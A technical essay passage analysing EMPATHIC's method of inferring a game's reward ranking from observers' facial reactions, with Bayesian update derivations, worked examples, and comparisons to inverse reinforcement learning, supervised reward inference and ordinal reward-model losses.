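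A network with 90,000 weights trained on 17 faces can easily learn coincidences, such as one observer's habit of blinking before a pickup. The auxiliary task is meant to reduce this risk, because features that help recognize nods and frowns are less likely to be coincidental. The team had some reason to expect it to help, since their first successful mapping used the gesture marks as its only labels. In the final version, the network had the best test loss with the auxiliary task but did better than chance without it, and Cui and colleagues later describe the task as optional. The network never takes the marks as input, so nobody has to annotate a new user's video.

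### Choosing the settings with so little data

Before training, the designers had to choose the window length, the learning rate, the number and size of the layers, λ₁ and λ₂, and the dropout rate. Dropout switches off a random share of a layer's units at each training step, so the network can't rely too heavily on any one unit. They chose a rate of 63%, which is high, probably because they had little data.

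Cui and colleagues chose these settings by random search, which means trying many random combinations and keeping the best. On a small dataset, the winning combination may simply be lucky. To guard against this, the team first set aside one randomly chosen episode from each observer for the final evaluation. They then divided the other 34 episodes in 17 different ways, once for each observer:

- One episode from that observer formed the validation set.
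- Half an episode from each of the 17 observers formed the test set.
- The remaining material, equal to 24.5 episodes, was for training.

In each case, the researchers kept the version of the network that had the lowest test loss during training. According to an appendix, they then chose the settings with the lowest average loss on the validation sets, but according to the main text, they used the test sets. Loss on the test sets would look better because those sets had already been used to choose which version of the network to keep. The episodes set aside at the start avoid this problem.

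In all 17 divisions, the training data included some video of the person in the validation episode. The search therefore favored settings that work on new episodes from people already in the training data, which is an easier problem than interpreting the reactions of someone new.

The team used the same divisions to test which parts of the design mattered. They compared the full network with versions without the auxiliary task, with only facial action units as input, and with only head motion as input, each with its own random search. The full network had the lowest average validation loss, and its loss varied least between observers. Face and head movements therefore seem to carry partly different information, which would make sense if people tend to frown at losses and nod at pickups.

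### Keeping the game out of the input

The network receives no information about the state of the game or the bus's last action. Cui and colleagues left these out so that the same mapping could work in other tasks, which may have no grid or bus. Including them would also cause a problem in Robotaxi itself, because every parked car in the training data is worth −5. A network that received the map could get almost every label right by checking which object the bus had hit, without using the face. If an observer wanted the bus to hit parked cars, the network would still output −5 at every crash, however delighted the person looked.

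The network lacks context that a human viewer would use. A frown means something different when the bus has just missed a passenger than when it has just hit a car. If two collisions happen within a couple of seconds, their windows overlap, so the network gets much of the same video for both. A designer could perhaps supply some context, such as the time since the last collision, without revealing which object was involved.

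### Learning directly from video

The team also tried to do without OpenFace by training a single system on the images. A convolutional neural network (CNN) called ResNet-18 extracted features from each frame, and a long short-term memory network (LSTM) processed the sequence. The system's training loss never fell below what it would have reached by ignoring the video and always assigning each reward value a probability equal to its share of the data.

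Cui and colleagues mainly blame tuning for the failure on Robotaxi, because the system was too large for an extensive random search and they had to adjust its settings by hand. They add that they may have had too little data to train a CNN. The first explanation fits the result better. A large network with too little data usually memorizes its training examples and then fails on new ones, but this one failed on its training examples. In the museum study by Li and colleagues, a CNN combined with a recurrent network learned to predict feedback from faces, though with hundreds of participants and labels from deliberate keypresses. The failure on Robotaxi is therefore weak evidence about whether learning from raw video can work.

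More recent results from raw video are weak too. *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (Parreira, Spitale and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that uses two sets of webcam recordings. In one set, 45 people watched 46 videos, 40 of which showed a robot or a person failing at something. The organizers' CNN predicted from a viewer's face whether the video showed a failure. Its balanced accuracy, which counts both classes equally, was 0.504, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

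In the other set, 29 people watched 30 videos that stopped before the outcome and predicted whether things would end well or badly. A larger CNN inferred each person's prediction from about two seconds of their facial expressions, with an AUC of 0.564. Three teams entered valid models, and each beat the organizers' baseline in at least one part of the competition. The test sets included only nine and six people, but none of them had appeared in the training data. The viewers seem to have had no stake in the outcomes, so their faces may have shown little.

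Better measurements of the face may help more than larger networks. In *Why the face?* (Parreira, Bremers and colleagues, 2025), bystanders wore a neck camera that filmed the face from below the chin, and a model called NeckNet-18 reconstructed their facial points and head motion. An error detector built on this data outperformed detectors built on OpenFace or ordinary video. It generalized especially well when the researchers trained and tested it on the same people. However, users have to put the camera on, which removes some of the appeal of implicit feedback.

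Differences between people remain the harder problem. *Training Models to Detect Successive Robot Errors from Human Reactions* (2025) also reports models that generalize across interactions with the same person, but it does not test them on new people.

### Emotion classifiers with a fixed table

Training a reaction mapping requires paid observers and a task whose rewards the designer already knows. Arakawa and colleagues needed neither for their robot car because they used MicroExpNet, a compact network that sorts images of faces into eight categories, and converted its output into feedback with a fixed table. In the table, only "happy" counts as positive, and "neutral" and "surprise" have no entry. A designer can apply such a table to a new task immediately, and anyone can read it and see the assumptions behind it, which nobody can do with EMPATHIC's 90,000 weights.

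But even when the classifier reads an expression correctly, the table can assign it the wrong value. The 15% error rate that Arakawa and colleagues report covers only the classifier. In Robotaxi, nods were a better sign of a pickup than smiles, but a classifier that looks at single images of a face can't detect a nod. A table of +1 and −1 also can't represent that a parked car is worse than a roadblock.

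The fixed table doesn't account for delay either, so Arakawa and colleagues had their learning algorithm credit each piece of feedback to several recent moves. In their simulations, the algorithm learned well even though it treated delays of zero, one and two steps as equally likely, when the simulated observers' true probabilities were 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. A simpler method that added the feedback directly to the task reward lost its advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning when the feedback was delayed. EMPATHIC handles delay within the mapping, since its network learns from the whole stretch of video after an event.

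One could also keep the emotion classifier and learn the table by counting how often each emotion follows each kind of event in recordings. This would require far fewer weights than EMPATHIC's network. Cui and colleagues compared their mapping with random guessing and with reduced versions of itself, but not with an emotion classifier, so it is unclear how much they gained by working with muscle movements. I suspect that nods and head shakes account for much of any gain, but their ablation does not establish this.

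### Multimodal language models

A multimodal language model accepts images or video along with text, so a designer could show it a recording and ask whether the person seems pleased. This would require no training recordings, and the model might use context that a fixed table leaves out. Published tests of such models on human-robot interactions are discouraging, though they measure something other than reward.

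*Social Human Robot Embodied Conversation (SHREC) Dataset* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents about 400 videos of people talking to Jibo, a small tabletop robot, in homes and student dormitories. Three trained annotators marked where the robot behaved with social competence and where it made a social error, such as carrying on after the person had left the room. The researchers asked 18 language and vision-language models to classify segments as competent, mistaken or neither. The best model had an accuracy of 0.32, no better than guessing among the three options, while a human reached 0.57. On the simpler task of detecting whether there was an error, the best model scored 0.55 and the human 0.77.

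Adding video made little difference. GPT-4o scored 0.25 from the transcript alone and 0.26 with images, while GPT-4o mini fell from 0.26 to 0.20 when images were added. These results may reflect the test more than the usefulness of facial expressions. The annotators relied more on what people said than on how they looked, and the image-based models received only 15 frames from each segment. The released videos have one frame per second, which is too slow to show a nod, whereas EMPATHIC's features come from video at 30 frames per second.

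The models in that test are also old. Weiner and Korpan (2026) set out to repeat the comparison in *Evaluating Social Reasoning in Embodied Vision-Language Models*, but the Gemini models that Lee and colleagues had used were no longer available. Weiner and Korpan tested Gemini Robotics-ER 2.0, a model specialized for robots, on the recordings of people sharing personal stories with Jibo at home. It scored 0.296 from the transcript and 0.311 with one still image added. On a task of identifying the social skill involved, such as engagement or turn-taking, adding the image lowered its score from 0.382 to 0.342. The newer model did about as well as the older ones, but one still image is a poor test of whether it can read a reaction.

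None of these studies tests whether a model can infer what a person wants, and there appears to be no published test of a multimodal language model that ranks rewards from people's faces. Work on other signals has come closer. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) recorded the mouse movements and estimated gaze of 59 online workers as they read answers from language models. In one version of the task, the workers saw two answers side by side and chose the one they preferred. Models that used only the text predicted the choice with about 55% accuracy, and adding the mouse and gaze data raised accuracy to 64%. The mouse data helped more than the gaze data, partly because people have to scroll through long answers.

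As in EMPATHIC, Chang and colleagues learned what the behavior meant from people whose preferences they knew. Their method doesn't use facial expressions, which they mention only as a possible future input. As of mid-2025, Candon's framework for human-robot interaction didn't use facial expressions either. She told AIhub that its first version inferred what a robot should do from the person's actions in a pizza-making task, and that she planned to add facial reactions and gestures next.

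## How do reactions become a posterior over rankings?

After each collision, the reaction mapping gives the agent a probability for each of the three reward values, and the map shows which object the bus hit. Together, these are evidence of what that kind of object is worth. If the bus hits a roadblock and the mapping gives +6 a probability of only 0.2, the rankings that make roadblocks worth +6 usually become less probable.

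### The derivation

Cui and colleagues derive their update rule in an appendix, writing m for a ranking, q for the event (here, the kind of object the bus hit) and x for the observer's reaction. The agent must compute P(m | q, x), the probability of a ranking given the event and the reaction. The network can provide P(q | x, m), the probability of the event given the reaction and a ranking, because a ranking pairs each reward value with exactly one kind of object. If ranking m makes roadblocks worth −1, then hitting something worth −1 means hitting a roadblock, so the network's output for −1 is also the probability, under m, that the bus hit a roadblock.

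The proof starts by writing the joint probability of all three variables in two ways:

P(q, x, m) = P(q | x, m) · P(x | m) · P(m)

P(q, x, m) = P(m | q, x) · P(q | x) · P(x)

Cui and colleagues then assume that reactions are independent of the ranking, so that P(x | m) = P(x). Setting the two right-hand sides equal and canceling P(x) gives

P(m | q, x) · P(q | x) = P(q | x, m) · P(m)

They treat P(q | x) as the same for all six rankings, so it drops out when the agent rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. This leaves

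P(m | q, x) ∝ P(q | x, m) · P(m)

where ∝ means "is proportional to".

Over a whole episode, the agent multiplies one likelihood per event. Let p(r | x) be the network's output for reward r after reaction x, and let m(q) be the value that ranking m gives to event q. After n events,

P(m | all events and reactions) ∝ P(m) · p(m(q₁) | x₁) · p(m(q₂) | x₂) · … · p(m(qₙ) | xₙ)

Cui and colleagues use a uniform prior in all their main tests, so P(m) has no effect on the result. At the end of a recorded episode, they take the ranking with the highest posterior as their estimate. When the agent learns live, it updates the posterior as reactions come in and follows a near-optimal policy for the most probable ranking so far.

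### A worked example

Suppose the bus hits one object of each kind, and the network produces these invented outputs:

| Object hit | Probability of −5 | Probability of −1 | Probability of +6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Roadblock | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Parked car | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The agent scores a ranking by taking, from each object's row, the probability of the value the ranking gives that object, then multiplying the three probabilities. For the true ranking, the score is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.120. The six rankings' scores sum to 0.256, and dividing each score by this sum gives the posterior under a uniform prior.

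| Passenger | Roadblock | Parked car | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +6 | −1 | −5 | 0.120 | 0.469 |
| +6 | −5 | −1 | 0.072 | 0.281 |
| −1 | +6 | −5 | 0.020 | 0.078 |
| −5 | +6 | −1 | 0.012 | 0.047 |
| −1 | −5 | +6 | 0.016 | 0.063 |
| −5 | −1 | +6 | 0.016 | 0.063 |

The true ranking is the most probable, but it has less than half of the total probability. The agent is fairly sure that passengers are worth +6, since the two rankings with that value have a combined probability of 0.75. It is much less sure which of the other two objects is worse. The roadblock's outputs don't help settle this, because they are equal for −5 and −1. The parked car's outputs favor −5 over −1 by 5 to 3, which is the only reason the true ranking is more probable than the one that swaps the two negative values.

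More events with the same outputs would concentrate the posterior on the true ranking. After a second round, the true ranking would have a probability of 0.70 and the swapped one 0.25. Each round multiplies the odds in favor of the true ranking over the swapped one by 5/3, so they pass 20 to 1 after six rounds. The ranking that swaps the passenger and the roadblock becomes 6 times less probable relative to the true one with each round, so it is 36 times less probable after two.

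Because the probabilities are multiplied, one confident mistake can also outweigh several correct readings. Suppose the observer grimaces at a phone message just as the bus picks up a passenger, and the network gives −5 a probability of 0.60 and +6 a probability of 0.01. That reading favors −5 over +6 by a factor of 60. An ordinary pickup in the example favors +6 over −5 by a factor of 3, so the agent needs four of them to outweigh the mistake. A designer could limit this effect by keeping every output at or above, say, 0.05.

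In practice, a program would add the logarithms of the probabilities, because the product of many probabilities soon becomes too small for a computer to store accurately. It needs only nine running totals, one for each combination of object and reward value, and the order of events does not matter. Ten kinds of object and ten known values would give 3,628,800 rankings, but standard algorithms for matching objects to values could still find the best one quickly. Collecting enough reactions to tell ten values apart would be much harder.

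### When some events are more common than others

Cui and colleagues justify the assumption that P(x | m) = P(x) by noting that the human observes the reward. This supports only the weaker claim that, once the reward is known, the reaction doesn't also depend on which object produced it. The ranking still affects how often people smile, nod or frown, because it determines how often each reward occurs.

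Suppose half of all collisions are with roadblocks, a quarter with passengers and a quarter with parked cars. Observers nod after 60% of collisions worth +6 and 10% of the others. They then nod after 22.5% of all collisions if passengers are worth +6, but 35% if roadblocks are, so the probability of a nod depends on the ranking. In general, reactions are independent of the ranking only if all three kinds of collision are equally common.

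The exact update starts from a different factorization:

P(m | q, x) ∝ P(x | q, m) · P(q | m) · P(m)

P(q | m) is the probability of hitting, say, a roadblock if the observer's ranking is m. The bus's program doesn't know what the observer wants, so this probability is the same for every ranking and drops out. That remains true when the agent learns live, because the observer's wishes can influence the bus only through reactions that the agent has already counted. If the reaction depends only on the reward, P(x | q, m) is the probability of that reaction after a reward of m(q). By Bayes' rule, this is proportional to the network's output for m(q) divided by f(m(q)), where f(r) is the share of training events that had reward r. The corrected update is

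P(m | q, x) ∝ P(m) · p(m(q) | x) / f(m(q))

This correction comes from an analysis of the formula and isn't part of Cui and colleagues' derivation. It assumes the network's outputs are accurate for the training data and that people react to each reward as the training observers did. If the three rewards were equally common in training, f is always 1/3 and the correction has no effect.

Without the correction, the agent can become almost certain about a reward even if the network has learned nothing from faces. Such a network minimizes its loss by always outputting the training frequencies. Suppose these are 0.25 for −5, 0.25 for −1 and 0.5 for +6, and the bus hits ten roadblocks. The likelihood is 0.5¹⁰ if roadblocks are worth +6 and 0.25¹⁰ if they are worth −1 or −5, a ratio of 1,024. The agent then assigns 99.8% probability to roadblocks being the best thing on the map. With the correction,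 every factor is 1 and the posterior stays equal to the prior.

The size of the error depends on how uneven the collisions are. If the bus hits each kind of object equally often, every ranking's score includes the same product of frequencies, so the error cancels. The worked example needs no correction because it has one event of each kind. But an agent that learns live heads for whatever it believes is best, so its collisions soon become uneven. If +6 was the most common reward in training, an agent that believes roadblocks are good becomes more convinced each time it acts on that belief and hits one. If +6 was rare in training, the bias works against whatever the agent pursues.

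The imbalance in Robotaxi is probably modest. The bus that generated the training data aimed for each kind of object about equally often, but its accidental collisions were probably less even. Each policy treated passengers as −1 obstacles and parked cars as −5 obstacles, except when they were its target. The bus therefore had more reason to avoid cars than to avoid passengers, which would make pickups the most common event.

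Even a modest imbalance can let a method beat random guessing without using faces. The same program drove the bus in the recordings that Cui and colleagues set aside for evaluation, so those recordings should share the imbalance. The uncorrected rule tends to match the most common event with the most common training reward, and here that match is correct. With the same invented frequencies and an episode of ten passengers, five roadblocks and five parked cars, a network that ignored the face would favor the true ranking over the one that swaps passengers and roadblocks by 2⁵, or 32 to 1. This doesn't show that EMPATHIC beat random guessing this way, but a fairer baseline would run the same update with the training frequencies in place of the network's outputs.

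Individual habits can cause a similar error. Suppose something about an observer's resting face makes the network double the odds of +6 at every event. The agent will then favor +6 for whichever object the bus hits most often. Dividing by the training frequencies doesn't remove this bias, because the bias is specific to one person. A designer could reduce it by comparing each reaction with the same person's reactions to other events.

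### One reaction counted twice

Multiplying the likelihoods assumes that, for a given ranking, each reaction provides separate evidence. This often fails when collisions come close together, because their reaction windows overlap. Suppose the bus hits two parked cars within a second, the observer grimaces once, and the network outputs 0.5 for −5 and 0.2 for +6 for both collisions. The agent multiplies the odds of −5 over +6 by 2.5 twice, a total factor of 6.25, when one grimace justifies a factor of only about 2.5.

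Over a whole episode, such double counting makes the posterior too confident. Rankings that the agent gives a 95% probability will be correct less than 95% of the time. Moods have the same effect over longer periods. An observer who stays annoyed for half a minute may frown through several unrelated events, and the agent will treat each frown as new evidence.

A common remedy in statistics is to raise the likelihood to a power w between 0 and 1:

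P(m | all events and reactions) ∝ P(m) · (product of the likelihoods)ʷ

With w = 1 this is the ordinary update, and with w = 0 the agent ignores the reactions. If the agent has counted every reaction exactly twice, w = ½ undoes the error. In the worked example, w = ½ would lower the posterior probability of the true ranking from 0.469 to 0.310, and that of the ranking with the two negative values swapped from 0.281 to 0.240. A designer could use recordings with known rewards to find the w at which the posterior probabilities match how often the rankings are correct, though with only 17 observers the estimate would be rough.

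Under a uniform prior, raising every event's likelihood to the same power never changes which ranking is most probable, so EMPATHIC's estimates from recorded episodes would stay the same. The power matters if the prior favors some rankings, or if the agent uses the probabilities themselves, for example to decide whether it has learned enough to stop exploring. To change the order of the rankings, a designer would have to discount overlapping events more than isolated ones. Even then, a reaction could be blamed on the wrong event. If the bus hits a parked car and then a roadblock, and one grimace at the car falls within both events' windows, a lower weight makes the grimace count less against the roadblock, but it still counts against it.

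This remedy is also analysis, not a finding of Cui and colleagues. They mention the opposite change, noting that their inference would converge faster to the correct ranking if it gave the likelihood more weight. That is plausible when they pool data from all observers and the network is right on average. But if the network makes wrong predictions from a particular person's face, more weight would make the agent converge to the wrong ranking sooner.

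### Inferring reward from choices

Researchers computed posteriors over reward functions before EMPATHIC, but they mostly used people's actions as evidence. Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring a reward function from the behavior of someone pursuing it. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir argued that behavior usually fits many reward functions, so an agent should compute a probability for each instead of choosing one.

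Their likelihood comes from an assumption about how well the expert chooses. If the reward function is R, the probability that the expert takes action a in state s is proportional to

exp(α · Q*(s, a, R))

Here Q*(s, a, R) is the expert's expected return from taking action a and acting optimally afterwards. α represents confidence in the expert's ability to choose well. When α = 0, every action is equally likely, and when α is large, the expert almost always takes the best one.

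Suppose a person driving the Robotaxi bus reaches a fork with a roadblock on the left and a parked car on the right, and nothing else matters. The driver goes left. With α = 0.5, the probability of this choice is 0.88 if the roadblock is worth −1 and the car −5, and 0.12 if the values are the other way round. A single turn therefore favors the true ranking by a factor of 7.4. With α = 0.1, the same turn favors it by a factor of only 1.5. The strength of the evidence depends heavily on α, which the designer has to supply. In EMPATHIC, the strength depends on how closely particular reactions were associated with particular rewards in the recordings.

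Ramachandran and Amir also multiply the likelihoods of separate observations. They can justify this by assuming that the expert's policy doesn't change with what happened earlier. This assumption is harder to defend for facial reactions, which change as people get used to the agent.

"Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning" lets rewards take any value in a range, so it can't list all the candidates as EMPATHIC does. Its algorithm, PolicyWalk, draws samples from the posterior by taking small random steps from one reward function to the next, updating the best policy when it changes. The paper tests PolicyWalk on randomly generated problems with 10 to 1,000 states. One simulated expert had nearly learned the best policy, and the other looked only a limited number of steps ahead. PolicyWalk's estimates were closer to the true rewards than those of an earlier algorithm by Ng and Russell.

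One of their theorems bears directly on EMPATHIC's habit of acting on the most probable ranking. If an agent is uncertain about the reward and won't learn more, the policy with the highest expected return is the one that is optimal for the average reward, weighted by the posterior. In the worked example, the two approaches give the agent these values:

| Object | Value under the most probable ranking | Average value under the posterior |
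|---|---|---|
| Passenger | +6 | +3.81 |
| Roadblock | −1 | −1.50 |
| Parked car | −5 | −2.31 |

Suppose the bus can reach a passenger only by driving through two roadblocks or one parked car, and ignore discounting. Under the most probable ranking, the two roadblocks together reduce the reward by 2 and the car reduces it by 5, so the agent drives through the roadblocks. Under the average values, the roadblocks reduce it by 3.00 and the car by 2.31, so the agent hits the car. Given the agent's uncertainty, hitting the car has the higher expected reward, because there is still a 34% chance that roadblocks are worth −5 each. With only six rankings, the average is as easy to compute as the maximum. But it relies on the probabilities being right, which makes double counting and uneven event frequencies more serious problems.

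Jeon and colleagues extend this kind of likelihood to other human choices in their theory of reward-rational choice. To use it, a designer has to specify a set C of options that the person could have chosen and a function ψ that translates each option into robot behavior. The probability that the person chooses option c is then

P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

where r is the reward function, the sum runs over all options c′ in C, and β plays the role of α. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning is the case in which the options are everything that the expert could have done. For an off switch, the options are pressing it, which translates into the robot staying where it is, and not pressing it, which translates into the robot carrying on. Pressing it is then evidence that the robot's plan was worse than standing still. Leaving it alone is evidence too.

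It is unclear what options a person would be choosing from when they wince, or which robot behavior a wince stands for. The theory would be easier to apply under Crivelli and Fridlund's view that faces are tools of social influence, since a scowl could then stand for the robot giving up its plan. Jeon and colleagues accept that their formalism won't apply to all types of feedback.

Their method for combining evidence is still useful. If several signals are independent given the reward function, the agent can multiply their likelihoods, even if the signals are of different types. Bayes' rule doesn't require every signal to be a choice, so the agent could multiply the likelihood of a grimace by that of a press on the off switch. It would need the corrected likelihood for the grimace, because the network's raw output also depends on how common each reward was in training. But if the person grimaces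 and hits the switch in the same moment of alarm, the two signals aren't fully independent.

Jeon and colleagues also suggest that an agent can use its posterior to ask for whichever kind of feedback it expects to be most informative. In the worked example, most of the remaining uncertainty is about which of the two bad objects is worse. If the agent asked the observer and got a reliable answer, the probability of the true ranking would rise from 0.47 to 0.79, so a well-timed question could replace many observations.

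### Training a model to infer the reward directly

The likelihoods of Ramachandran and Amir and of Jeon and colleagues are only as accurate as their assumptions about human rationality. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reviews several results showing that an agent that is wrong about how a person makes decisions almost always infers the wrong rewards. In tasks with continuous actions, even a tiny error in the assumption can cause an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred rewards.

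Schwarzer and colleagues therefore do without a model of how people choose. They assume a collection of many tasks with known rewards and examples of behavior in each. A network turns the examples from one task into a summary of that task, and another network takes the summary and a state and predicts the state's reward. Training minimizes the average squared error of these predictions:

E[(g(S, f(T)) − R(S))²]

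T is the set of behavior examples, f produces the summary, S is a randomly drawn state, g predicts its reward, and R(S) is the true reward. The states with known rewards needn't appear in the behavior. For example, a person could point toward a shelf without reaching it, while the reward labels cover the whole room.

Like EMPATHIC, Supervised Reward Inference trains a network to infer a reward from what a person does. EMPATHIC's network makes a prediction for one event at a time, and Bayes' rule then combines the predictions, whereas the network in Supervised Reward Inference receives all the behavior together and has to learn how to combine it. In principle, it could learn to treat two crashes followed by a single grimace as only one piece of evidence, so it doesn't need to assume that reactions are independent.

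Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, as the number of training tasks grows, the predicted reward approaches the posterior mean, which is the average reward given the observed behavior, because this average minimizes expected squared error. They use a general version of Ramachandran and Amir's theorem to show that a policy optimized for the predicted reward approaches the best expected return achievable given that behavior.

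The proof assumes that the networks can represent the correct answer, that training finds the best possible weights, that the labeled states cover every state the agent can reach, and that behavior in use comes from the same distribution as behavior in training. No real training run is sure to meet all of these conditions, and the theorem doesn't give the number of tasks needed. It also guarantees only the average reward. In the Robotaxi example, an ideal model would output 3.81, −1.50 and −2.31, but not the six probabilities behind them. An agent could plan with these numbers, but it couldn't tell how sure to be about the ranking.

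In Supervised Reward Inference, the prior comes from the training tasks. If passengers are worth +6 in 90% of them, the model's estimate will lean toward that value whenever the behavior is ambiguous. Changing the prior generally means reweighting the training tasks and training again, because the model outputs an average, which doesn't contain enough information to recover the likelihood. With EMPATHIC, one can choose a prior over rankings after training and divide out the training frequencies of the rewards.

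The tests used simulated robot arms and simulated demonstrators. In one task, the arm had to pick up an object and carry it to a goal, but the demonstrations only showed the arm reaching toward the goal without picking anything up. Schwarzer and colleagues trained the model on 1,280 tasks, with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 labeled states in each. They then trained policies on the inferred rewards and scored how close the object came to the goal, with 0 for no progress and 1 for reaching it. The policies averaged 0.82, compared with 0.90 for policies trained on the true rewards. Three methods that imitate demonstrations scored zero or below, as expected, since no demonstration showed the arm picking anything up.

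The model also worked with demonstrations that were consistently wrong. In the hardest version, the arm traced a circle around the goal's mirror image. On a simple reaching task, policies trained on the inferred rewards still scored 0.93, compared with 0.96 for the true rewards. Because the mistake always has the same form, the model can learn to reverse it. A facial reaction could also be useful even if it usually meant the opposite of what a designer expected, as long as it was consistent.

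A separate comparison used small grid worlds and simulated people with various biases, such as shortsightedness and overconfidence. In every condition, Supervised Reward Inference did at least as well as an earlier method by Shah and colleagues, which first learns how people plan and then uses that to infer their rewards. However, each demonstrator's bias was the same in training and testing, and the model received the demonstrator's complete policy rather than a few observed actions.

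The main practical obstacle is the amount of data required. On the harder pick-and-carry task, with demonstrations that circled the mirrored goal, the score fell from 0.78 with the full training set to 0.02 with 80 tasks and 100 labeled states in each. Some inferred reward functions also gave high values to the wrong states, especially where labels were sparse, and the policies learned to exploit these errors.

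None of these experiments used human reactions. Schwarzer and colleagues mention EMPATHIC's facial expressions as a possible source of reward labels when the true rewards are unknown, and leave this to future work. Using faces as the behavior itself would require recordings from many tasks, with the same object's value varying from task to task. In EMPATHIC's recordings, every passenger is worth +6. Renaming the objects in the game logs to create all six rankings would turn the 51 recordings into 306 training examples, but these would show the same 17 faces, so the model would learn little more about how new people react.

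## What does the order of the rewards add, and what does a ranking leave out?

Because cross-entropy depends only on the probability the network gives to the correct label, it treats −5, −1 and +6 as three unrelated labels. Suppose the bus has hit a roadblock, so the correct label is −1. Both of these outputs give −1 a probability of 0.3, so they have the same cross-entropy:

| P(−5) | P(−1) | P(+6) | Cross-entropy | Binary loss | Total |
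|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.20 | 0.11 | 1.41 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.20 | 0.92 | 3.04 |

The first output indicates a large negative reward instead of a small one, while the second indicates a large positive reward. To penalize the second error more, Cui and colleagues added the binary loss, which depends only on the probability of the correct sign. The total loss gives it a weight of 2 and leaves out the auxiliary task.

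Cui and colleagues compute the binary prediction from the network's three scores but don't give the formula. The table is based on the assumption that the probability of a negative reward is the sum of the probabilities of −5 and −1. If they instead compared the higher of the two negative scores with the score for +6, the totals would be 1.51 and 3.40. Either way, the total is more than twice as large when the network gets the sign wrong.

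The binary loss also changes how each training example adjusts the network. With the second output, cross-entropy alone would lower the scores for both wrong labels. Adding the binary loss pushes the score for +6 down three times as strongly and slightly raises the score for −5, which is wrong but has the correct sign.

With unlimited data and a perfectly flexible network, the binary loss would make no difference. Like cross-entropy, it is lowest on average when the network's probabilities match the real frequencies, so both losses can be minimized together. But a small network trained on 17 people will make mistakes, and the binary loss makes them more likely to involve the size of a reward instead of its sign. Cui and colleagues didn't test a version without the binary loss, so nobody knows how much it helped.

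### Using the whole order

The three ordered rewards, −5, −1 and +6, have two boundaries between them, but the binary loss uses only the one between −1 and +6. If the bus picks up a passenger and the network gives +6 a probability of 0.3, the loss is the same whether most of the remaining 0.7 goes to −1 or to −5, even though −5 is further from the true reward of +6.

These two cases would have different losses if the loss function had one term for whether the reward is better than −5 and another for whether it is better than −1. If the network assigns probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 to −5, −1 and +6, the loss for a pickup is −ln 0.9 − ln 0.3 = 1.31. If it assigns 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, the loss is −ln 0.4 − ln 0.3 = 2.12.

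Ordinal regression is the general name for methods that predict ordered categories in this way. Its best-known form is the proportional odds model, which *Order Matters*, a paper on such methods, credits especially to McCullagh (1980). Applied to Robotaxi, the model would reduce each reaction x to one score s(x), which is roughly how pleased the person looks, and compare it with two thresholds, α₁ < α₂:

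P(r > −5 | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(α₁ − s(x)))

P(r > −1 | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(α₂ − s(x)))

With thresholds of −1 and 1, for example, the scores give these probabilities:

| Score s(x) | P(−5) | P(−1) | P(+6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.73 |

As the score rises, the most probable reward moves from −5 through −1 to +6. The model learns the thresholds from the data, so a designer needs to supply only the order of the categories, not the distances between them.

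This works well only if the reactions fall on a single scale, with reactions to roadblocks between reactions to parked cars and reactions to passengers. Smiles might not fit on that scale. If people smile both in frustration at a bad crash and in delight at a pickup, a smile is evidence for −5 and +6 but against −1. A model that treats the rewards as three separate labels can represent this, but one with the thresholds above can't, because no score makes −1 less probable than both −5 and +6.

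The model also assumes that each feature of a reaction shifts the odds by the same factor at both boundaries, which is probably false for nods. Suppose all three events are equally common, and an observer nods after 60% of pickups and 10% of each kind of crash. Compared with no nod, a nod multiplies the odds that the reward is better than −1 by 13.5, but the odds that it is better than −5 by only about 4.8. A network could avoid this problem by using a separate score for each boundary, but it would have to learn the boundary between −5 and −1 from differences between reactions to the two kinds of crash. In EMPATHIC's recordings, the timing of single gestures hardly distinguished those reactions. With so little data on that boundary, the simpler binary loss was a reasonable choice.

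The order is easier to use when people react in words. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model, a network that scores a language model's answers, on conversations between people and chatbots. They used another language model, gpt-oss-120b, to sort the user's reply to each answer into one of five levels: explicit rejection, error correction, neutral, positive engagement and explicit satisfaction. They dropped the neutral replies and numbered the other levels from 1 to 4, which left about 186,000 labeled answers. Some of these replies, such as "This is wrong", are explicit feedback, while an interested follow-up question is closer to implicit feedback such as a nod.

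Peng and colleagues do use the full order in training. Their loss has one term for each of the three boundaries between the four levels:

L = −Σₖ [ 1(y > k) · log P(y > k | x) + (1 − 1(y > k)) · log(1 − P(y > k | x)) ], for k = 1, 2, 3

Here y is the label, x is the conversation with the answer, and 1(y > k) is 1 if the label is above k and 0 otherwise. The network is wrong at all three boundaries if it labels an explicit rejection as explicit satisfaction, but at only one if it labels the rejection as an error correction.

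The final score assumes that the levels are equally far apart, although the loss does not. The score equals 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3), so moving from rejection to correction adds as much as moving from engagement to satisfaction. Nothing in the users' messages shows that these steps are equal.

Peng and colleagues found that their model separated well-received answers from badly received ones across different conversations better than models trained on pairs of answers did. They credit this partly to the ordinal loss, but they didn't train the same model with another loss. The test labels also came from much the same process as the training labels, which favors their model. Some labels may not reflect the user at all, because the instructions allowed gpt-oss-120b to choose a level based on its own judgment of the answer's quality when a message was unclear.

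### Different mistakes, same τ

Suppose EMPATHIC's network could distinguish positive rewards from negative ones but always split the probability of a negative reward equally between −5 and −1. Swapping the roadblock and the parked car in a ranking that puts passengers first would then not change the ranking's likelihood. After enough events, the two passenger-first rankings would each have a probability of about 0.5, and the other four would have probabilities close to zero.

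Entropy measures how much uncertainty remains in such a distribution:

H = −Σ P(m) ln P(m)

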